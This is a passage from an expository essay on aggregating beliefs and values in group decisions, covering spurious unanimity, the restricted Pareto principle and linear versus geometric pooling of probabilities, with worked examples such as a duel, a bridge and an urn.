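The members could agree that the policy must ignore coins, but by their own estimates both would lose, because they would give up bets that each expects to win. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion by which borrowing limits, transaction costs and other restrictions on trade can be desirable when beliefs differ. Restrictions also weaken the link between accurate prediction and influence. Blume and Easley show that when people cannot trade on every contingency, those with more accurate beliefs may not win out in the long run.

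### When the other side knows something

Bob's willingness to bet may be evidence. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who start from the same prior probabilities, have different private information, and know what kind of information the other has. If they discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable, the discussion reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable.

An example shows why the bet does not take place. A cake is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Bob will pay Ann 2 if it is green, and Ann will pay Bob 1 if it is red and 3 if it is blue. Ann can see only whether the cake is blue, and Bob only whether it is red.

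Suppose the cake is green. Ann knows that it is red or green, so she expects to gain (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and accepts. Bob knows that it is green or blue, so he also expects to gain 0.5 and would accept. But Ann would have refused if the cake were blue, so Bob infers from her acceptance that it is green and withdraws. If the cake is red, Bob stays in, so Ann infers that it is not green and withdraws.

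Bets can survive discussion if the members' priors differ, but private information still makes people more careful. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that each person will then bet on or against an event if the odds are favourable enough, but will refuse both bets over a range of odds in between. This result requires private signals that vary continuously and smoothly, and it fails when there are only finitely many possible signals.

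Critch's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the members have already learned all they want to from each other. If they have not, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that each member could state how their beliefs would depend on the other's, and a procedure could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and the paper does not say how to choose among them. Kobayashi's *Equilibrium Contracts for Syndicates with Differential Information* (1980) extends Wilson's problem to members with different private information and uses Aumann's notion of common knowledge to define contracts that no subgroup has reason to abandon.

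### Where the starting weights come from

Pareto optimality allows any starting weights, and the coin example shows roughly how much they matter. A starting ratio of 5 to 1 in Ann's favour helps her about as much as seeing four more heads than tails. If Bob is right and neither of them learns, about twenty tosses will typically cancel that advantage. If both learn, their predictions converge and the ratio stops changing, so the advantage may last for ever.

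The same gap exists in insurance. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) notes that Borch's condition leaves infinitely many ways to share a risk, one for each choice of weights. Hans Bühlmann and William Jewell proposed in 1979 selecting one by a condition of long-run fairness. Bargaining may also settle the choice. In *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020) analyse a two-stage game for members whose private information becomes public by the time they carry out the agreement. As the obstacles to bargaining vanish, the efficient outcomes all satisfy a solution that Roger Myerson derived from axioms in 1984.

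If the members instead trade in a market where they can bet on everything, their starting weights depend on what each of them owns. In QuantEcon's example, two people with logarithmic utility divide a fixed total income in every period. Before any trade, the first person's share is random and the second gets the rest. The first expects to receive half of the total on average, while the second expects the first to receive five sevenths. The first person's starting weight in the market is 10/17, or about 0.59. It exceeds half because the second person's optimism about the first one's income raises the price at which the first can sell claims to it.

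## Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Ann and Bob both accept the bet on the cake's colour because each is 90% sure of winning it, and they cannot both be right. Any rule that satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle must still count their agreement in the bet's favour. Mongin coined the phrase *spurious unanimity* for a shared preference that the members hold for conflicting reasons. Unanimity is *genuine* if they also share the reasons. In his view, spurious unanimity gives a group no reason to do what its members all want. His paper on the subject, written in 1997, influenced other researchers for nearly two decades before a journal published it.

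### The bridge and the duel

Mongin's main example is a bridge between two countries. L is poor but not miserable, with old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful social life. Its neighbour T has grown rich quickly, at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organization will pay for a bridge across the border river once the people of L agree, and they all do. One group expects many products, people and techniques to arrive from T, and hopes they will end what it sees as L's backward way of life within a generation. The other group loves that way of life and thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so it expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient.

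The two groups disagree about what the bridge will do and about what would be good for L. Combining each belief with each set of values gives four possible views of the bridge:

| | T will transform L | T will take little interest in L |
|---|---|---|
| **The old way of life should go** | Good (first group) | Harmless but disappointing |
| **The old way of life should stay** | A disaster | Good (second group) |

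If the first group is right about T and the second is right about what is worth keeping, the bridge is a disaster, although everybody wanted it. Mongin concludes that the organization should not base its case for funding on this agreement.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. One of them will die if they fight, but either can still back out. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses. A man who gives himself a probability p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 from fighting, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6. Both men can prefer to fight only if their beliefs contradict each other, because their true chances of winning add up to 1.

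Suppose each man is 90% sure of winning the duel. Each then expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the equally weighted sum of their expectations, each based on the man's own beliefs, is 0.8. If both expectations use the same probability that the first man wins, the sum is −4 whatever that probability is, because one man is certain to gain 1 and the other to lose 5.

Gilboa and his coauthors argue only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel. A group that was sure the first man would win, and gave his utility more than five times the weight of the other man's, would still have its own reason to favour the duel.

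### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin derives his conclusion from three claims about any defensible version of the Pareto principle:

1. The group should have reasons for ranking the agreed option higher.
2. The members' preferences are not, in themselves, such reasons.
3. The group may draw its reasons only from the members' preferences and from the members' own reasons for them.

The demand for reasons is natural if we regard a group as an agent. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, notes that many people are reluctant to do so, though economists with little sympathy for the idea of group minds often treat a family as a single consumer.

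Mongin supports the second claim with an example about tastes. Someone who prefers reading to gymnastics has not shown that they should read instead of exercising, or that the public should spend more on libraries. This is still true if everyone shares the taste. People may also have overlooked some consequences of what they prefer, such as the ways a new bridge might redirect trade.

The third claim reflects the individualism behind the Pareto principle. A group that only follows its members cannot add its own opinions about T's businessmen or the value of old crafts.

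If the group can use only preferences and reasons, and preferences are not reasons, it must rely on the members' reasons alone. When unanimity is spurious, these conflict, and the group would need a principle of arbitration to choose between them, which the third claim does not supply. The agreement therefore gives the group no reason to want or oppose the bridge, and Mongin writes that the group's deliberation has "no determinate outcome". The members need not be irrational, since each may have a coherent case for the bridge.

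A defender of the Pareto principle might answer that the group need not decide between the camps, because it will want the bridge whichever one it sides with. This holds only if the group must adopt one camp's beliefs and values together. The group could instead agree with one camp about what T will do and with the other about what L should preserve, and the two views in the table that combine the camps this way give no strong reason to build.

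### How easily such agreements arise

Mongin shows how to construct a spurious agreement for almost any two people. Suppose the first prefers outcome c to outcome c′ and the second prefers c′ to c. Suppose also that the first thinks event E more likely than not and the second thinks it less likely than not. Let act a yield c if E occurs and c′ otherwise, and let act b do the reverse. For member i, the expected utility of a minus that of b is

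[pᵢ(E) − pᵢ(not E)] × [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)].

Both factors are positive for the first member and negative for the second. The product is positive either way, so both members prefer a, although they disagree about which event is more likely and which outcome is better.

Contradictory beliefs can produce agreement even when both members think the same event is more likely than not. Suppose Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.6, and both agree that a spinner has a 0.8 chance of landing on red whether or not there is a flood. The probability of "flood and red" is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for Ann and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for Bob. If Ann gets the banana when that event occurs and Bob gets it otherwise, Ann thinks she has a 56% chance of getting it and Bob thinks he has a 52% chance, so both prefer this arrangement to its reverse.

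Any chance of red between about 0.72 and 0.83 would also have worked. If both thought a flood unlikely, we could instead enlarge the event by adding some of the dry winters. In Savage's framework, finely divided events can replace the spinner. Two members therefore have infinitely many spurious agreements there if their probabilities differ and they rank one pair of outcomes in opposite order.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes such an agreement about voting rules. Some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both camps support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

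Whether an agreement is spurious depends on what counts as a reason. Mongin counts probabilities and utilities as reasons because he models a rational person using subjective expected utility. He suspects that other theories that base choice on beliefs and desires would produce similar cases, but he does not investigate this. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves a related result, that one variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting members' tastes even when they all regard the same set of probabilities as plausible.

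### What the argument adds to the impossibility theorem

In *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) report that Mongin traced his 1995 impossibility theorem to spurious unanimity. The proof requires a genuine agreement as well as a spurious one. The banana example, in which Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, shows how the two combine. Suppose the group gives a flood probability q, and assigns utility w to Ann getting the banana, 1 − w to Bob getting it, and 0 to both getting coconuts.

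A group can follow every agreement that does not depend on opposed beliefs and still choose from many values of q and w. For example, both members would like a fair toss for the banana, and both would rather stake that prize on a spinner with an agreed 0.81 chance of success than on a flood. If the group follows them in all such cases, q must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If it also follows their agreements about lotteries with known odds, w must lie between 0 and 1. The averaged group, with q and w both at 0.5, meets both conditions.

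Now add the river act, in which Ann gets the banana if the river floods and Bob gets it otherwise. Each gives themselves a 0.8 chance. Both would prefer this act to a fair toss even if it carried an extra risk of spoiling the banana, as long as that risk was below 37.5%. To agree with them in every such case, the group must value the unspoilt river act at 0.8 or more. Its value to the group is

wq + (1 − w)(1 − q),

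which is an average of q and 1 − q. Neither can exceed 0.8, and they cannot both equal 0.8. The average therefore reaches 0.8 only if w = 1 and q = 0.8, which is Ann's position, or w = 0 and q = 0.2, which is Bob's. The spurious agreements have eliminated every compromise that the others allowed.

The theorem alone does not show which requirement to give up. To use it against the Pareto principle, one must first argue that the group should maximize expected utility, which supporters of the own-belief weighted sum deny. Mongin's argument from reasons does not need that premise. It applies to any group that ought to have reasons and must take them from its members, including one that ranks acts by the own-belief weighted sum. Mongin considers this argument a quicker route to the same conclusion but concedes that it is less sharp than a mathematical result, and he regards the two as complementary.

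### Opposed values without uncertainty

Mongin extends his argument to cases where everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to end L's traditional way of life and make its poor better off. The *cynics* welcome the end of tradition but would rather keep the poor as they are, because better-off people may demand more say in politics. The *sentimentalists* want to help the poor but would mourn the old ways. As an illustration, suppose the cynics value the two effects at +3 and −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3. Both then value the bridge at +2 overall and support it, although they disagree about whether each effect is good or bad. Mongin thinks the group should not endorse this agreement either, because it would still have to decide which effects are beneficial.

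This extension also counts against many political compromises, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, treat tastes and beliefs differently. People commonly accept trade based on different tastes as desirable because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. On that view, the cynics and sentimentalists have struck an acceptable bargain, while at least one of the duellists has probably made an error. This reply is less convincing if the members' values are moral judgements about what is good for L, since many people think that such judgements can be mistaken too.

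### Respect for the members' own judgement

The standard defence of the unrestricted ex ante principle, set out in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, starts from free choice. If Ann chooses one option over another, we infer that she prefers it, and if Ann and Bob choose to trade, we infer that both are better off. Someone who blocks the trade because it rests on a disagreement about facts replaces the traders' judgement with their own.

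Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, distinguishes two versions of this defence. In the "pluralist" version, rational people can start from different prior probabilities, so a disagreement is no evidence that anyone has reasoned badly, and the group has no error to correct. In the "liberal" version, a member may well have made a mistake, but people have a right to make mistakes where their own interests are at stake.

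The pluralist version is a better answer to Gilboa and his coauthors than to Mongin, who does not accuse anyone of irrationality, and reasons can conflict even if they are all reasonable. The liberal version gives the group a reason to let the duellists fight, but that reason is their right to decide, which would apply just as much if nobody else could see why they wanted to fight. A group can respect that right without ranking the duel above peace. This distinction matters less when the group itself has to act. The organization that funds the bridge cannot simply stand aside, because there will be no bridge without its money.

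### Whether probabilities are reasons at all

A more technical defence is that the members' beliefs may not really conflict. If the value of a banana can depend on whether the river floods, Bob's choices fit Ann's flood probability as well as his own. He can then be described as sharing her beliefs but valuing a banana more in a dry winter. Under that description, their bet on the river is an ordinary trade that gives him the banana when he values it most.

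If probabilities are only part of a mathematical representation of preferences, we have no basis for choosing between this description and the usual one, so we cannot tell spurious unanimity from genuine unanimity. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) therefore notes that, for conditions that refer to members' beliefs, the probabilities and utilities must both fit each person's preferences and be that person's actual rationale for them.

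Mongin's argument needs this assumption, and he explicitly sets aside utilities that vary with the state. The objection is therefore serious for the insurer who sees only how experts rank insurance policies. It is much weaker in L, where people can explain why they want the bridge. If one group predicts that a lot of goods will arrive from T and the other predicts very few, their beliefs conflict in the ordinary sense, whatever probabilities a theorist assigns to them.

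### Levi's hypothetical members

In 1990, the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested restricting the Pareto principle in response to the impossibility results. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) describes the method, which pairs every member's probabilities with every member's utilities. This turns a group of n people into n² actual and hypothetical members, and the method then aggregates all their preferences. For Ann and Bob, the two hypothetical members are Carol and Dan, who made simple averaging work in the banana example.

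Under this method, the duel loses its unanimous support. A person with the first man's values and the second man's beliefs gives the first man a 10% chance of winning and so expects 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 from the fight. The opposite pairing gives the same result, so two of the four members now oppose the duel.

Hild objects that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we list only "duel" and "no duel". Each man values the duel at 0.4, and since this description contains no uncertainty, exchanging beliefs changes nothing. All four members then favour the duel. If we divide "duel" into "the first man wins" and "the second man wins", two of them oppose it, although neither man's beliefs or values have changed.

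Hild proves that a rule of this kind can be unaffected by such changes only if it ignores the hypothetical members altogether. Under fairly mild conditions, some endless sequences of finer and finer descriptions make the group's choice keep switching back and forth. Aggregating only the members' actual rankings avoids this, because a finer description doesn't change those rankings.

Levi suggested in letters to Hild that choosing the right level of description may itself be an ethical and political judgement. Hild answers that the members would then disagree about the right level too, and that whoever chose the description could manipulate the decision. For the duel, Levi's suggestion seems good enough, since nobody would defend a description that leaves out who dies. The choice is harder for a company deciding whether to build a factory abroad. Its directors could describe the results by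 whether the exchange rate rises, by how much it rises, or by what happens to share prices as well, and none of these levels of detail is obviously the right one.

Mongin's distinction has the same difficulty, because people who share their reasons at one level of detail may disagree at the next. Levi later traced his dispute with Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish to how far beliefs can be separated from value judgements.

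### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

Nehring thinks the force of the Pareto principle depends on how the members are related to the decision. In his main example about probabilities, two people consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making only if the chance of both events occurring is above 10%.

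| | First event | Second event | Both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Do not invest |
| Investor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Do not invest |
| Group, averaging each event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Invest |

The investors want the same thing and both reject the investment, but each is confident of the event that the other doubts. Nehring assumes they know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss.

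If they are investing their own money and will share the profits, their interest is a shared *self-interest*, and Nehring thinks they should not invest. Each has considered the other's opinion and still rejects the 25% figure, so investing based on that figure would be paternalistic towards both.

Now suppose they are trustees who manage a child's inheritance. They have a shared *responsibility*, and their wishes carry no weight of their own. Their opinions matter only as information about the two events. Since the events are independent, the trustees' agreement on 9% adds no information to their opinions about each event, so the group need not accept that figure. The trustees also can't appeal to a right to make mistakes, because the money belongs to someone else. Nehring concludes that the group may be right to invest. He admits that this is close to a paradox, because either trustee acting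 alone would be right to refuse.

The 25% comes from averaging. If the group instead takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, it gets 0.3 for each event and 0.09 for both, and it agrees with its members. But Nehring proves that no method that combines opinions one event at a time and treats everyone equally can avoid such conflicts in every decision.

His proof uses three people and six independent events in three pairs. The project succeeds if both events in at least one pair occur. Suppose each person assigns a probability of 0.9 to each event in one pair, with a different pair for each person, and 0.1 to each of the other four events. All three then put the chance of success at about 81%. Now suppose each person's two 0.9s fall in different pairs, arranged so that every event still receives one 0.9 and two 0.1s. All three then put the chance of success at about 18%.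 The group's probabilities are the same in both cases, so with a threshold of 50% the group must go against a unanimous opinion in one of them.

Under Nehring's distinction, the liberal defence is strongest in the duel and the cake bet, where the members risk what is theirs. It has little force for a court or for experts who advise an insurer. L's people are deciding partly for themselves and partly for the next generation, and councillors deciding about a river they live beside are in a similar position. Nehring leaves open how to treat groups whose members have both a responsibility and a legitimate interest of their own.

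## Counting only agreements about acts with agreed probabilities

Nehring's two investors disagreed about the probabilities of both events their project needed, yet each gave the project a 9% chance of success. Gilboa and colleagues think a group should accept a shared figure like this one, even if it distrusts agreement based on conflicting beliefs. Their *restricted Pareto principle* applies only to acts whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too.

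In the banana example, the coin act qualifies because Ann and Bob agree on the odds of a coin toss. The river act does not qualify, because Ann thinks it gives her a 0.72 chance of getting the banana and Bob thinks it gives her a 0.18 chance. The averaged group that chose the coin therefore complies with the restricted principle, and so would a group that opposed the duel.

### The theorem and its proof

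Gilboa and his coauthors work in Savage's framework and assume that the members and the group all maximize subjective expected utility. They prove that the restricted principle holds if and only if

p₀ = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ and u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ,

where the λs add up to 1. (Adding a constant to u₀ makes no difference.) The result for utilities is Harsanyi's. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because a principle about agreed events turns out to limit what the group can believe about disputed ones.

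The proof starts with any event E that every member gives a probability of one half. One act yields x if E occurs and y otherwise, and a second act does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two acts, whatever they think of x and y, so the group must be indifferent as well. If the group prefers x to y, it can be indifferent only if it also gives E a probability of one half.

Suppose that each member considers A exactly as likely as B, but the group considers A more likely. A theorem by Alexey Lyapunov guarantees that there is an event to which every member and the group give a probability exactly halfway between their probabilities for A and "not B". A member who gives A and B each a probability of z gives this event ½z + ½(1 − z) = ½. The group gives it more than ½, which the previous step ruled out. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of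 the members' probabilities for it. Lyapunov's theorem also guarantees events with probabilities between those of any other two events, which makes the dependence linear. The λs add up to 1 because everyone gives the certain event a probability of 1.

By Lyapunov's theorem, there are events of every probability on which the members agree. Acts based on these events can produce any lottery, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to the utilities. Conversely, if p₀ and u₀ have the form above, the group shares every probability on which the members agree. Its expected utility for an act with agreed probabilities is then a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, so the group is indifferent between two such acts whenever all the members are.

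An example shows how agreed events constrain beliefs about disputed ones. Ann and Bob now distinguish three kinds of winter and disagree about all of them:

| | Dry | Mild flood | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Ann and Bob agree that a spinner lands on red a quarter of the time, whatever the weather. Ann gives the event "a mild flood, or a dry winter and red" a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.5, and Bob gives it 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The group must therefore give it 0.5 too. Averaging their probabilities does this, since 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. A group that gave a dry winter 0.4 and each of the other two winters 0.3 would give the event 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4, which violates the principle.

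### What the theorem permits

The weights on both probabilities and utilities can be negative. With probability weights of −0.5 for Ann and 1.5 for Bob, the probabilities in the example become 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The group is then certain of a flood, although Bob gives a dry winter a probability of 0.2 and Ann thinks one more likely than not. If the only question is whether the river floods, and Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, every probability from 0 to 1 is a weighted combination of theirs, so the principle allows the group to hold any of them.

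Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions of the kind Harsanyi and Mongin used would make the weights non-negative or positive. For the weights on beliefs, it is enough to add a condition about bets that yield x if an event happens and y otherwise. If all the members prefer x to y, and all would rather bet on one event than on another, the group must have the same preference between the bets. Under this condition, the group would give a dry winter a probability of at least 0.2, since both members would rather bet on a dry winter than on a spinner with any chance of winning below 0.2.

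Without such conditions, the group can also adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's, which fits poorly with the theorem's purpose. Gilboa and his coauthors worried that a ruling party might cite the impossibility theorems as an excuse for not trying to represent the whole of society. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) finds that a utilitarian planner who reasonably wants protection against the members' beliefs being wrong always selects a single member's belief. Averaging becomes possible again only if the members have different tastes and some beliefs in common.

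Averaging also makes the group reject a belief that Nehring's investors share, which is that the two events are independent. The averaged group accepts their 9% for the project and gives each event a probability of 0.5, so it must believe that if the first event occurs, the second has a chance of only 0.09/0.5 = 18%, not the 50% that independence would imply. The restricted principle does not protect the investors' agreement about independence, because independence is not an event.

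### Mongin's urn

Two members can agree on a probability because neither knows what the other knows. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains few white balls, say one in ten. Two members each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two).

Before the draws, the probability that the number of white balls is even is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A member who draws a black ball raises it to 0.9, and a member who draws a white ball lowers it to 0.1, because the total is then even only if the other ball is white too. If both draw white balls, both answer 0.1. The observer, who knows how the experiment works, can infer both draws from these answers and therefore knows that the number of white balls is even.

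The restricted principle gives the wrong result here. The members agree on 0.1, so any combination of their probabilities with weights that add up to 1 is also 0.1. The group would have to stake a prize on an odd number that its members' answers have ruled out.

Mongin directed the example at a restriction he had considered himself, which counts a shared preference only if the members agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. If everyone prefers outcome c to c′, we can set each member's utilities for them at 1 and 0. For each member, the expected utility of a bet that yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise is then the probability that member gives E. If the members agree that one event is likelier than another, they all prefer the bet on the likelier event for the same reasons, so the group must prefer it too.

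The example depends on the members having different private information, the observer learning only their probabilities, and the members not hearing each other's answers. If they heard them, each would infer that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would become certain of an even number. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of such exchanges, someone could design a case that needs more. The objection is therefore stronger against polling experts separately than against following a committee that has discussed the question.

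Discussion doesn't remove every problem of this kind. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes people who all believe Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think the government's advisers predicted harm and are right, while others think the advisers predicted no harm and are wrong. Dietrich calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*, because the members share a belief but hold it for conflicting reasons.

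### Averaging before and after the evidence

Suppose Ann and Bob are waiting for a reading from an upstream gauge. Ann assigns a probability of 0.9 to a high reading, and Bob assigns 0.1. If the reading is high, Ann will assign a probability of 0.8 to a flood, and Bob will assign 0.2. The group averages their probabilities with equal weights.

| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading and flood | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
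| High reading, no flood | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| High reading | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The reading is high. If the group averaged Ann's and Bob's probabilities before the reading and now updates the average by Bayes' rule, its probability of a flood is 0.37/0.50 = 0.74. If Ann and Bob update first and the group then averages their new probabilities, its probability of a flood is 0.5.

A group that takes a new average whenever its members change their minds will therefore abandon its own plans, and others can exploit it. Before the reading, it would pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods, with a refund if the reading is not high. After a high reading, it would sell the ticket back for 0.55, losing 0.15. An outsider could add a side bet on the reading, at odds the group finds attractive, so that the group also loses when the reading is not high.

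0.74 equals 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. Averaging first is therefore the same as averaging afterwards with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so influence shifts to the better predictor, as under Critch's rule. A group that averages can be consistent over time if it keeps a record of who predicted what. According to Dietrich, if the group's beliefs must depend only on what its members believe now, averaging is consistent only if one member gets all the weight, even when the weights can vary with the members' opinions.

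### Linear values and geometric beliefs

Dietrich looks for rules that make a group rational both at a time and over time. A rule in this sense takes the members' preferences, each of which fits expected utility, and returns a group preference that also does. It must work for every set of beliefs that leaves at least one state possible in everyone's opinion. Dietrich imposes three axioms:

- *Dynamic rationality*: when all members learn that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that event.
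- *Minimal Pareto*: if the members have the same probabilities for all events and are all indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the members' preferences do not make the group's preferences jump.

Minimal Pareto is weaker than the restricted principle. It applies only when the members agree about everything, including the grounds for their beliefs, which also rules out indirectly spurious agreement. With the members' values held fixed and at least three states, Dietrich proves that a rule satisfies the axioms if and only if

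u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ and p₀(s) = k · p₁(s)^α₁ · … · pₙ(s)^αₙ,

where the αs are non-negative and add up to 1, and k rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The group combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights on values can be negative unless we strengthen the Pareto condition. If the members' values can change, the weights may depend on those values but not on anyone's beliefs.

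In the gauge example with equal weights, "high reading and flood" gets √(0.72 × 0.02) = 0.12 before rescaling, and "high reading, no flood" gets √(0.18 × 0.08) = 0.12. These are equal, so the group's probability of a flood after a high reading is 0.5. The group also gets 0.5 if the members first update on the high reading, to 0.8 and 0.2, and then combine their probabilities.

Suppose everyone learns that one of two states, s and t, is the true one. The members' odds between s and t stay the same, and by dynamic rationality so do the group's. But the members' beliefs now consist only of those odds, so the group's odds between s and t can depend on nothing else. For any third state r, the odds of s to t multiplied by the odds of t to r must equal the odds of s to r, both for the members and for the group. The function that turns the members' odds into the group's must therefore preserve products,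 and the only continuous functions that do so are products of powers. Since the group must adopt any belief that all its members share, the powers add up to 1. With only two states, this argument doesn't apply, and linear averaging also satisfies the axioms.

Geometric pooling also solves the urn example. Each member has drawn a white ball, so each assigns probability zero to the cases in which their own ball was black. Two white balls is the only case that both still consider possible, so multiplying their probabilities eliminates all the others. Averaging assigns 0.1 to that case and 0.45 to each of the cases with one white ball. Dietrich's theorem still holds if the group must update on what a single member learns in private, provided that every α is positive.

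This works because drawing a ball rules some cases out completely. Suppose instead that two members both start at 0.5 and each moves to 0.8 after an independent hint that favours a flood by 4 to 1. Together the hints favour a flood by 16 to 1, which justifies a probability of 0.94, but geometric pooling gives 0.8. Giving each member a power of 1 would yield 0.94. But the group's probability would then also be 0.94 if both members had seen the same hint, even though they both believed 0.8.

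### Whether averaging and updating should commute

An advantage of linear pooling over geometric pooling is that an event's pooled probability stays the same when the group divides the event into more specific possibilities. If Ann gives a flood probability 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, both methods yield 0.5 with equal weights. Suppose the group then distinguishes mild floods from severe ones. Ann gives these 0.72 and 0.08, and Bob gives them 0.02 and 0.18. Linear pooling still gives a flood 0.5. Geometric pooling gives each kind of flood 0.12 and a dry winter 0.4 before rescaling, so the probability of a flood falls to 0.24/0.64 = 0.375, although neither member has changed their mind.

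Dietrich replies that real people change their minds when they start to consider finer distinctions, so linear pooling is not stable in practice either, but an ideal agent would use the finest description from the start. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find out whether a perfectly rational group could exist, but it gives little help to a council that has to decide how many kinds of flood to list.

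Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions dynamic rationality itself. Suppose one expert gives "no outbreak" of a disease a probability of 0.9 and a mild outbreak 0.1, while another is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. The first expert becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe, so an equal average of their updated opinions gives each possibility 0.5. If we instead average the original opinions and then update, a mild outbreak gets only 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Yang considers a low figure reasonable because the first expert has just made a bad prediction, which the updated opinions don't reflect. Dietrich's theorem does not cover this case, since there is no state that both experts consider possible.

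Yang also proves an impossibility theorem for a decision-maker who uses experts only for their beliefs and supplies the utilities. The theorem has three conditions. The decision-maker prefers an act whenever every expert's probabilities favour it, the decision-maker values an act at least as highly when all the experts become more optimistic about it, and pooling and updating commute. Under these conditions, the decision-maker must always adopt the same expert's beliefs. Geometric pooling escapes this result because it can violate the first condition. In the urn example, both members' probabilities favour betting on an odd number, but the group bets on an even one.

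Yang therefore requires pooling and updating to commute only when the experts gave the evidence the same probability beforehand, so that the evidence reveals nothing about who predicts better. Together with the two conditions about respecting the experts, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling with fixed weights.

Both theorems are correct, so the choice between the two methods depends on the group. Linear pooling suits a panel that keeps records of its members' forecasts and whose members have already shared what they know. Geometric pooling is better for a group that knows only its members' current beliefs, especially if those beliefs may rest on private information. Dietrich conjectures that a group cannot avoid choosing, because satisfying the full restricted principle as well as dynamic rationality and continuity would require one member to dictate the group's beliefs.

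### Fixing the weights

Some later work keeps the linear form but uses conditions that restrict the weights further. The *belief-proof* Pareto condition of Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. It holds exactly when the group's beliefs and utilities are each a weighted average of the members', with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This excludes the group that is certain of a flood when neither Ann nor Bob is. The result holds in both Savage's framework and Anscombe and Aumann's. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group approximately satisfies conditions of this kind, it still combines tastes and probabilities in an approximately linear way.

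Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that the theorem of Gilboa and his coauthors lets a group choose new weights for every set of preferences. If the group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, the theorem's claim about utilities can be trivially true. For example, in a parliament of 300 that distinguishes twenty outcomes, any utility function is usually a linear combination of the members' utility functions.

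To fix the weights, Brandl compares what a group would prefer under different sets of member preferences. Suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and one member, Carol, is indifferent between all acts. Carol then comes to prefer one of the two acts, and her beliefs give the outcomes of both acts the same probabilities as the group's beliefs did before the change. Brandl's axiom of *restricted monotonicity* requires the group to prefer that act too. Together with some milder conditions, the axiom implies that a member's weights can depend only on that member's own preferences.

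An act is redundant if every member finds it exactly as good as some other available act. A further axiom requires that the group's ranking of the remaining acts not depend on redundant ones, which keeps the weights fixed. If the rule also treats all members alike, the group must take the simple average of the members' probabilities, rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and add the rescaled utilities. Brandl proves this for at least three members and four outcomes, leaving aside groups whose members all have the same or opposite tastes.

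Rescaling makes the weight given to Ann's banana depend on what else is on the menu. If the menu gains a pineapple that Ann values twice as much as a banana, a banana falls from 1 to 0.5 on her scale. It then counts half as much as before against Bob's banana, although Ann likes bananas as much as ever. The approach also remains open to the updating objection, because the group averages probabilities linearly.

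### Shared values without a shared belief

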